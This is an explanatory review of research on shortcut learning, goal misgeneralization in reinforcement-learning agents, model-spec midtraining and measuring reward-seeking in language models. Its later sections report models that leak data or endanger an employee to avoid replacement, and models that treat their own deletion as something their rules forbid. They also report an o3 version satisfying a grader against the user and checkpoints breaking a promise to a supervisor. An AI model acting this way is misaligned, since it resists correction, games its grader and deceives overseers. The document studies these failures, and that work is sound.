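They also show this in a small network with 500 hidden units that separates two groups of points on a plane. In one version of the data, the network had to use both horizontal and vertical position, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap so that horizontal position alone could separate the groups. The network now ignored vertical position and drew its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, using the Adam optimiser and adding common forms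 of regularisation (methods that discourage overly complex rules) did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs did, which supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature.

The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out that the 2020 paper, which defines starvation only by its end result, does not directly show the gradients shrinking during training. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features can protect the network from overfitting if the dominant one remains reliable in new data. Both papers on gradient starvation suggest that this may help explain why networks generalise well.

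Researchers also use the term for a weaker effect. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learn grammatical patterns before meaning because the error changes more steeply in the directions that affect grammar. But in the approximation behind its proof, each direction improves at its own rate, regardless of the others. A network would therefore learn meaning later, but learning grammar first would not prevent it from learning meaning.

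### Varying how reliable a cue is early in training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether early experience with a cue affects later reliance on it. They assigned a texture to each of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and laid a texture faintly over every image. The object was the intended cue and the texture was the spurious one. During early training, the texture matched the object in 10% to 100% of the images, depending on the setting. With ten textures, a 10% match is chance, so at that setting the texture carried no information about the object.

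The researchers trained two convolutional networks from scratch in this way, then trained them further on data in which the texture was a strong guide to the answer. They tested the networks on conflict cases before this second stage and after one *epoch* of it (one pass through the data). The figures are averages over both networks and three seeds:

| Images with a matching texture in early training | Correct on conflict cases, before | Followed the texture, before | Correct, after one epoch | Followed the texture, after one epoch |
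|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.827 |
| 25% | 0.243 | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.154 | 0.558 | 0.006 | 0.981 |
| 75% | 0.088 | 0.747 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

How reliable a cue was early in training clearly affected whether the networks used it, but one epoch of the second stage removed most of this effect. After 48 epochs, the networks followed the texture in every conflict case, regardless of their early training.

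The effect of early training lasted longer in an experiment with handwritten digits. After one later epoch of texture-biased training, a small convolutional network was right on 63.3% of conflict cases if the texture had matched the digit 25% of the time in early training, and on 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time. A small attention-based network was right on 95.4% if the texture had matched 25% of the time in early training, and on 48.0% if it had always matched. An epoch on the small set of digits probably involved far fewer weight updates than an epoch on CIFAR-10, so the two results don't show how long an early advantage lasts in general.

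### Why blurring an image does not decorrelate its cues

Park and colleagues tested whether making images less clear would also stop a network from relying on texture. CIFAR-10 networks trained on degraded images in which the texture still always matched the object got no conflict cases right, even before the second stage.

Blurring affects how easily a network can extract a cue, while decorrelation affects how well the cue predicts the answer. With ten equally common objects, identifying the right one takes about 3.3 bits of information. A texture that always matches the object provides all of it, one that matches 75% of the time provides about 1.7 bits, and one that matches 10% of the time provides none. Blurring leaves these match rates unchanged, so it would remove the texture's information only if it made the textures impossible to tell apart.

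In the linear example, if blurring halves the size of both cues, the spurious cue still supplies 90% of the output. If blurring halves only the spurious cue, that share falls to 69%, but the model still follows the spurious cue when the two conflict. Blurring can make the problem worse if it hides an object's outline more than its texture. But if the spurious cue no longer predicts the answer, its best weight is zero, however large the cue is.

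Park and colleagues found the same difference when they froze the weights of pretrained models and trained only a new classifier on top. For one vision transformer, training on clear images with a 50% match rate gave 89.4% accuracy on test images with the training correlation, and training on degraded images with a 100% match rate gave 89.1%. On conflict cases, accuracy was 72.5% with the clear images and 3.7% with the degraded ones. These results show that models with almost equal scores can rely on different cues, but they are not evidence about early learning because the pretrained weights were frozen.

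### Goals that persist in trained agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the order of training in 298 agents. The agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each agent learned from scratch to reach one object, and many then trained to reach a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no reward.

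During a stage without a distractor, colour and shape gave the same information. To separate them, Brown and Young placed every pair of 24 objects in new mazes, making 276 test environments. They ran each agent 100 times in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object, calculated from three quarters of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

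Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour dominated in Scimeca and colleagues' images. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, which an agent trained only on the cross lacked. Earlier preferences could also weaken new ones. When an agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's preferences, but the researchers saw strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

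Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, draws on Rescorla's work in psychology and, like that work, predicts blocking and overshadowing. It represents an agent by ten hidden numbers instead of its 4.8 million weights. These numbers determine how much the agent values each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its two features. Training on a goal raises that sum until it reaches a target.

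In the simplest version, every feature learns at the same rate and has no effect on the others. If the target is *T* and the goal's current value is *v*, training adds (*T* − *v*)/2 to each of its two features. Geometrically, this is a *projection*: it moves the hidden numbers to the nearest point at which the goal has the target value. Repeating the Rescorla-Wagner rule until the error disappears leads to the same point. With a target of 1 and all values starting at zero, the results are:

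| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both goals mixed together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, red is already at 0.50 when the cross appears, so only half of the target remains to be learned, and that half is divided equally between red and the cross. The cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.50. If the first goal is instead a blue diamond, which shares no features with the red cross, all four features end at 0.50 in either order.

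The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. Fitted to all the agents, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct for 77.3%, so earlier training also affected the agents' preferences.

A version that used both goals but not their order did almost as well, at 87.1%. On training sequences that the researchers had not used for fitting, the difference in prediction error between the two versions was smaller than its statistical uncertainty. Order helped more when they fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict agents trained in two. In these mazes, knowing everything an agent had trained on was therefore much more useful than knowing the order.

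The choice of goals may be part of the reason. In half of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors, the two goals shared neither colour nor shape. Even when they shared a feature, mixing the goals in the simple version gives the cross a value of 0.33, not far from 0.25. Brown and Young also suggest that their method may not fully capture the effects of order. They trained each agent with only one seed and used one kind of network and one kind of maze, so other agents may depend more on order.

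### When does early learning last?

Early preferences survived a whole second stage in the mazes but mostly disappeared within one epoch on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is how much error remained when the second stage began. A cue can block another only if it already predicts the answer well. Before the second stage, even the best CIFAR-10 networks were right on only 30.5% of conflict cases, so using the texture could still reduce their error a lot.

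In the linear example, the result depends on how much of the correct output the intended cue already supplies when a spurious cue three times its size becomes perfectly reliable. If the intended cue supplies 30%, the spurious cue takes 90% of the remaining 70%, so it ends with 63% of the output and wins when the two cues conflict. If the intended cue supplies 95%, the spurious cue gains only 4.5%. The intended cue wins if it supplies more than 44% at the start of this second stage. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

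A model that learns the intended cue first may still come to rely on another cue later. Cross-entropy loss always leaves some error, which a more available cue can help reduce. Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which can gradually erase the effects of the starting point. In the linear example with perfectly redundant cues, even a slight penalty leads to the same final weights regardless of what the model learned first, and the larger cue again supplies about 90% of the output. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep cues decorrelated throughout later training, not just at the beginning.

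The second stage in the mazes was different because it usually gave the agents no reason to abandon their earlier preferences. Without a distractor, an agent learning to reach red crosses never meets a blue diamond, so it can earn full reward whether or not it still values blue diamonds. Brown and Young's equations imply that if the old goal were used as a distractor, the agent would come to value it less, because reaching for it would make the agent less likely to reach the rewarded object.

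## When does a hidden cue become a hidden goal?

An image classifier that follows a spurious cue simply gives a wrong answer. The maze agents in the last experiments took many steps to reach an object, and much of what they learned, such as how to get around walls, had little to do with colour or shape. When the cues no longer appear together, an agent can keep these skills and use them to reach the wrong object.

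*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this in trained agents. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

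Reaching the end of the level is a *proxy goal*, an aim that differs from the intended goal but earns the same reward in training. An agent that competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations shows goal misgeneralization only if the feedback in training was correct. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for running right, an agent that ran right would have learned what they taught it, and the reward would be at fault. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level.

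A program generated the levels, and their variety probably explains why the skill carried over. Agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. But the coin was at the end of every training level. Training can therefore be diverse enough to produce a general skill and still contain no conflict cases.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten seeds and also tested the agents with an invisible coin. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably collected coins by accident. The original agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent somewhat.

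### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent can also score badly because its skill has failed. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. On one, the system is an "agent" that acts to maximise some unknown reward, *R*. On the other, it is a "device", *d*, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any aim. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the possible rewards or all the possible rules:

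*p*(path | agent) = Σ *p*(path | *R*) *p*(*R*)

*p*(path | device) = Σ *p*(path | *d*) *p*(*d*)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if a model earns low reward in a new environment and the paths it takes there are, on average, more probable under the explanation that it is pursuing a goal than under the explanation that it is not.

For example, suppose a maze has 400 squares, each equally likely to be an agent's goal, and only one shortest route, 20 moves long, leads to a particular square. If the agent always takes the shortest route to its goal, the probability that it takes this route is at least 1 in 400. An agent moving at random in four directions would take it about once in a trillion tries. Some fixed rules are more likely than random moves to produce this route, but few of them would lead to the same square from many different starting points.

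Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. After the goal had moved, a path straight to its old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, as did a path to its new position. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of about 0.07. The researchers scripted these paths to represent each kind of behaviour rather than taking them from a trained network, so the test shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. In a game as complex as CoinRun, the sums are too large to compute, and it is hard to assign a prior probability to each possible goal.

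Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't need these probabilities. A system pursues a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. It is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform that task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that the system was capable of the intended task in the new setting. This excludes agents that do something else only because the intended task has become too hard.

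This definition also covers classifiers. Under it, the pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals counts as having the goal of detecting them, and any hidden cue that a model follows competently is already a hidden goal. That stretches the ordinary meaning of "goal". An agent can reach the same outcome by many different routes, which is better evidence that the outcome explains its behaviour than a classifier's single answer per image.

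### Corners, keys and walls

The clearest example of varied routes is a maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Each maze had a different layout, so the agent could not have reached the corner by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, every key was worth one reward, so an agent could concentrate on finding keys. The researchers then reversed the ratio. With six keys and three chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all six before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys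 in the corner of the screen.

The agent seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this proxy was easier to learn partly because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests. A frequent event gives a learner more to learn from, so frequency may influence which goal a model learns, somewhat as availability influences which cue it relies on.

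Different parts of one agent can also learn different proxies. These agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and they were not discernibly affected by whether a coin was visible.

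To see whether the actor followed the same proxy as the critic, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same aim would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor's proxy was moving right, while the critic's was being at the wall. These proxies never conflicted in training because the wall was solid. Even if a critic learned the true value of the coin, the actor might not go for it.

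### Colour or shape?

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use position to find it. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but good performance if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

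In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found a different explanation for this apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, but the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

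The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and still moved competently. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using red alone or green alone. An agent that uses only green cannot see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks the same to this agent as the yellow line did in training, so it goes to the line. The same agent therefore appears to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second.

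When Ramanauskas and Şimşek had agents choose between a red line and a green one on black backgrounds, about half preferred each. These preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. Something else must also matter, and at least one agent may have learned the shape. But much of the apparent conflict between colour and shape came from a cue that was not one of the two originally being compared.

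Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, and they attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks. That can't be the whole reason, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and the same training algorithm. The agents in the two studies saw objects at different resolutions. A maze square was up to 16 pixels wide in Brown and Young's study but less than three pixels wide in Langosco's largest mazes, which leaves little room to show a shape. The colours and backgrounds also differed, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

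### When the agent's own behaviour does the damage

CoinRun agents with the wrong goal mostly just miss a reward, but an agent studied by Shah and colleagues actively lowered its own score. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it.

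The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and scored far worse than random movement would have. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Pursuing the wrong goal competently therefore hurt its score more than getting stuck did.

The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. But while the expert led the way, following it had never conflicted with visiting the right spheres. The agent was also separately trained to predict its partner's position, which did not reward following but may have made the partner an unusually easy cue to use. Unlike most of the other examples, this agent came from an existing project that was not designed to produce the failure.

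An agent's own actions can also separate the cues. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. A shield destroyed any monster that ran into it. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In longer tests, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. The rules and starting conditions were the same as in training, but by destroying the monsters the agent had put itself in a situation it had rarely met there.

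Another agent earned reward for chopping down trees. The grid held at most ten trees. With nine standing, a new one appeared with a probability of about 0.29 at each step. This fell to about 0.09 with one tree and to one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so training did not distinguish between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. As it became more skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment, then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. This agent never stopped learning, so it could eventually correct the mistake.

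### Two goals with the same best actions

Shah and colleagues also give an example simple enough to calculate. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weights for price, stops and whether it flies at night, then books the highest-scoring one. The customer's real weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant has learned weights of +1, −5 and +2, as if the customer liked expensive night flights.

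| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Score with the real weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, booked | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New choice, option A | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New choice, option B | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight the customer booked, and they give the same result for the other past choice in the example. In the new, hypothetical choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which the customer would like least.

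*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this situation. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on all the training distributions. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first.

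Their lemma concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent that acts optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, this procedure may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof starts with an agent that always acts optimally for the wrong goal. Its actions in training are also optimal for the intended goal, because the two goals share their optimal policies there, so the procedure may produce this agent. The agent does very badly on the intended goal where the two goals diverge.

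The proof needs only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that whatever is best for the wrong goal in training is also best for the intended goal. The experiment with keys and chests doesn't meet even that half, because an agent that cared only about keys could collect every key, open no chests and earn nothing. The trained agent must have learned some mixture of the two goals, which Langosco and colleagues describe as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The lemma also applies only to optimal policies, and real training often stops at a policy that is good enough.

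### Answering as the evaluator would

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer programs are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The system could learn to report what it believes about each program or to predict what the engineer will think. They call the second kind of system an *evaluation simulator*.

If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, the simulator has an advantage. Suppose 2% of the programs contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses but the system can recognise. Honest answers would earn reward on 98% of the programs, and the simulator's answers would earn it on all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the environment, that every optimal agent is a simulator when the engineer makes predictable mistakes. Random slips don't necessarily have this effect,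 because the system can't predict them. A simulator that arises from predictable mistakes does not count as goal misgeneralization, because the fault is in the feedback.

Their main theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on programs with deliberately hidden bugs. Honest answers and answers that simulate the engineer's opinion both earn full reward on every training program, so if training does not favour one capable agent over another, it may produce the one that simulates. The truth is the intended cue, and the engineer's opinion is the spurious one. Adding harder programs to the training data would separate the two cues, but if the same engineer marks those programs, the reward will favour the spurious cue.

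### Is training really indifferent?

These results all depend on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. They state in the abstract that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This claim is stronger than the theorem because it omits the indifference condition.

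The assumption that training is indifferent between rules that fit the data equally well is doubtful. Gradient descent is strongly biased towards some of these rules, which is why the networks came to rely on colour from almost every random start. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, so training in CoinRun was probably far from neutral between the coin and the end of the level. But it was biased towards the wrong goal, so dropping the assumption of indifference makes the outcome more predictable without making it safer.

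Indifference is more plausible as a claim about what developers know, but the lemma then does little more than restate the assumption that developers can't rule out a bad agent. The lemma is still a useful correction to the idea that a correct reward and a perfect score guarantee the right goal. The way around it is to learn more about the biases of training. Brown and Young made some progress on this by predicting agents' preferences from their training history.

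The lemma also doesn't show how often training produces the wrong goal. It applies whether this happens in half of all runs or in one run in a million. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to fail, so these don't provide a rate either. The best figures come from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, but they cover only one small task. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one agent both moved competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly not see one like it.

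### Is the goal only an observer's description?

Shah and colleagues largely accept the objection that these agents have no goals, and that "it wants to reach the end of the level" is just a convenient summary of what a network does. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal or desire anything, and the anti-expert experiment would have ended just as badly if the network had no goal.

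We can still test a description of an agent's goal by checking whether it predicts what the agent does next. If the CoinRun agent had been heading for the wall, it would have stopped there, but it did not. Brown and Young's object scores could not have predicted their agents' choices so well if the agents had behaved erratically.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. This requires no access to the agent's thoughts. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop, so she intends them to grow. Ward and colleagues applied the test to the earlier CoinRun results. When a coin was placed directly in front of it, the standard agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient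 reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and aims, but only if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. No trained network is likely to meet both conditions. The test is also easy to pass. Even a thermostat would pass, because it stops heating a room that something else has already warmed.

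The case for a goal is therefore a matter of degree. "Keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" describes the CoinRun agent well, and that is hardly more than a habit. The agent that found the upper right corner of one unfamiliar maze after another is harder to describe without mentioning the corner. Evidence from inside the network could strengthen either description, but behaviour alone supports a description only for the situations tested. For example, "it goes for yellow" seemed to describe the agents in the coloured mazes well until Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried a green line.

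## What do language models learn from examples that fit several aims?

A language model trained on conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could learn to favour affordable things, American things or only the preferred cheeses. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test whether what a model reads before this training affects which aim it learns. Their cheese examples are matched cases because favouring affordability and favouring American culture lead to the same choice. A conflict case would be a choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap imported one.

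The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that could continue a text but had not yet learned to hold a conversation. They wrote two versions of a *Model Spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained each copy on a large set of artificial documents about its own version, a stage called midtraining because it comes between general training on text and fine-tuning on example conversations. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

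The copies generalised differently. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas the fine-tuning had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy agreed more with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents discuss these values openly, so they could have produced the result without the cheese conversations. To check this, the team trained some models on the documents and then on general instructions with no cheese preferences. These models showed the values less than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations, so the cheese conversations must have strengthened the value that the documents had linked to them. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because it was not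 enough for the two to appear together.

The documents work somewhat like the starting weights in the earlier two-cue example. Both values fit the cheese conversations equally well whichever documents the model was trained on, but the documents affect which value the conversations strengthen. It is less clear how strong the value is in either copy. The main results for affordability come from choices between items, and those for pro-American values come from political opinions, so they show little about what a copy would do if the two values conflicted.

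### An agent that may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a safety problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with a single question and answer, so a model could fit them perfectly without learning anything that would carry over to this situation.

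Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, both open models. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Midtraining therefore made a large difference to Qwen2.5-32B and a modest one to Qwen3-32B.

Midtraining also gave similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples. But as the number of examples with reasoning grew towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate came close to zero with or without midtraining, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. The Decoder reports that the team studied only one kind of misalignment and did not compare midtraining with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward.

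Written rules can be as ambiguous as examples. Some models that learned a rules-only spec used those rules to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this misuse from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%.

### Does midtraining last?

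Other attempts to instil values by training on documents have had weaker or shorter effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction samples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. After further training in reasoning, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or when acting as agents. This suggests that later training can outweigh the effect of such documents, although the experiment does not directly test Li and colleagues'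 method because the documents were stories about AI systems, not explanations of a spec.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and found that midtraining improved results on most, but not all, safety tests. The team went many weeks without positive results. Its early models could state the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

The same team accidentally trained a model on examples that fit two different rules. It wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so it wrote examples of vague requests followed by clarifying questions. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but all of them fit both "ask if the request is vague" and "always ask", and only examples with clear requests could have distinguished the two rules.

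The usual tests can miss habits that a model learns from its training examples. When researchers removed examples that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 52% to 41%, but its score on a test of whether it would confirm a user's delusions hardly changed.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks and an automated *grader* scores the results, often by running tests on the model's code. The aim of doing the task as the developers intend fits this training particularly well, and so does the aim of doing whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases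 its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

If the developers want working code and the grader rewards it, a model that aims to do what the developers want and a model that aims for a high score will both write working code and get the same score. The evaluation simulator described earlier, which predicts an engineer's opinion instead of reporting the truth, succeeds for the same reason.

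These aims are harder to separate than the coin and the wall in CoinRun, where designers can move the coin during training. A language model's reward is the grader's judgement, so a reward-seeking model loses reward only if it wrongly predicts that judgement. Adding more graded tasks may therefore not help separate the aims, and more varied training may even favour reward-seeking.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows which aim it is following. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but technical data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, and it answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and long reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the final action.

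### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour changes. They call the method *Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning*.

They start with a choice that has no right answer, such as how to build a list in the programming language Python. A "comprehension" does it in one compact expression, while a "for-loop" adds the items one at a time. A language model then writes thousands of artificial memos, articles and papers about who prefers which style. One copy of the model under study trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. A second copy trains on the reverse. Both copies then receive ordinary programming tasks that don't mention either preference:

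| Copy | Grader's preference | Leadership's preference | If the model follows the grader | If the model follows the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | comprehensions | for-loops | comprehensions | for-loops |
| B | for-loops | comprehensions | for-loops | comprehensions |

The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use comprehensions:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, other authority prefers not-*f*) − rate(grader prefers not-*f*, other authority prefers *f*)

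Here *f* is the comprehension style. If copy A uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and copy B in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, even if it often uses comprehensions, because the habit raises both percentages equally.

The documents include an opposing authority because, in early experiments where they described only one authority's preference, models inferred that other authorities shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions.

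Suppose two beliefs have additive effects on a model's tendency to use comprehensions. Believing that the grader prefers them raises it by *g*, believing that the leadership prefers them raises it by *d*, and the opposite beliefs lower it by the same amounts. If the model assumes that the grader and the leadership always agree, the difference between the copies is 2(*g* + *d*). The beliefs are then redundant cues, so a model influenced only by the leadership's preference can look exactly like one influenced only by the grader's. If the documents make the two disagree, the difference is 2(*g* − *d*). This shows which preference has more influence but not how much either has, so a difference of zero could mean that neither matters or that both matter equally.

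The researchers repeated the procedure for two other choices of coding style and with two other opposing authorities (the users of language models and a fictional European law). For most comparisons they used log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65, slightly more than a rise from 50% to 80% (1.39).

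### The grader's influence grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to anyone the documents described.

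The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The researchers estimated a practically 100% probability that the average grader gap grew for each opposing authority. That estimate accounts for the limited number of answers but not for differences between training runs, and they studied only one run.

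The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. To finish a programming task, the model needed a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
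|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Its behavior changed more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then nearly always kept its promise, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward.

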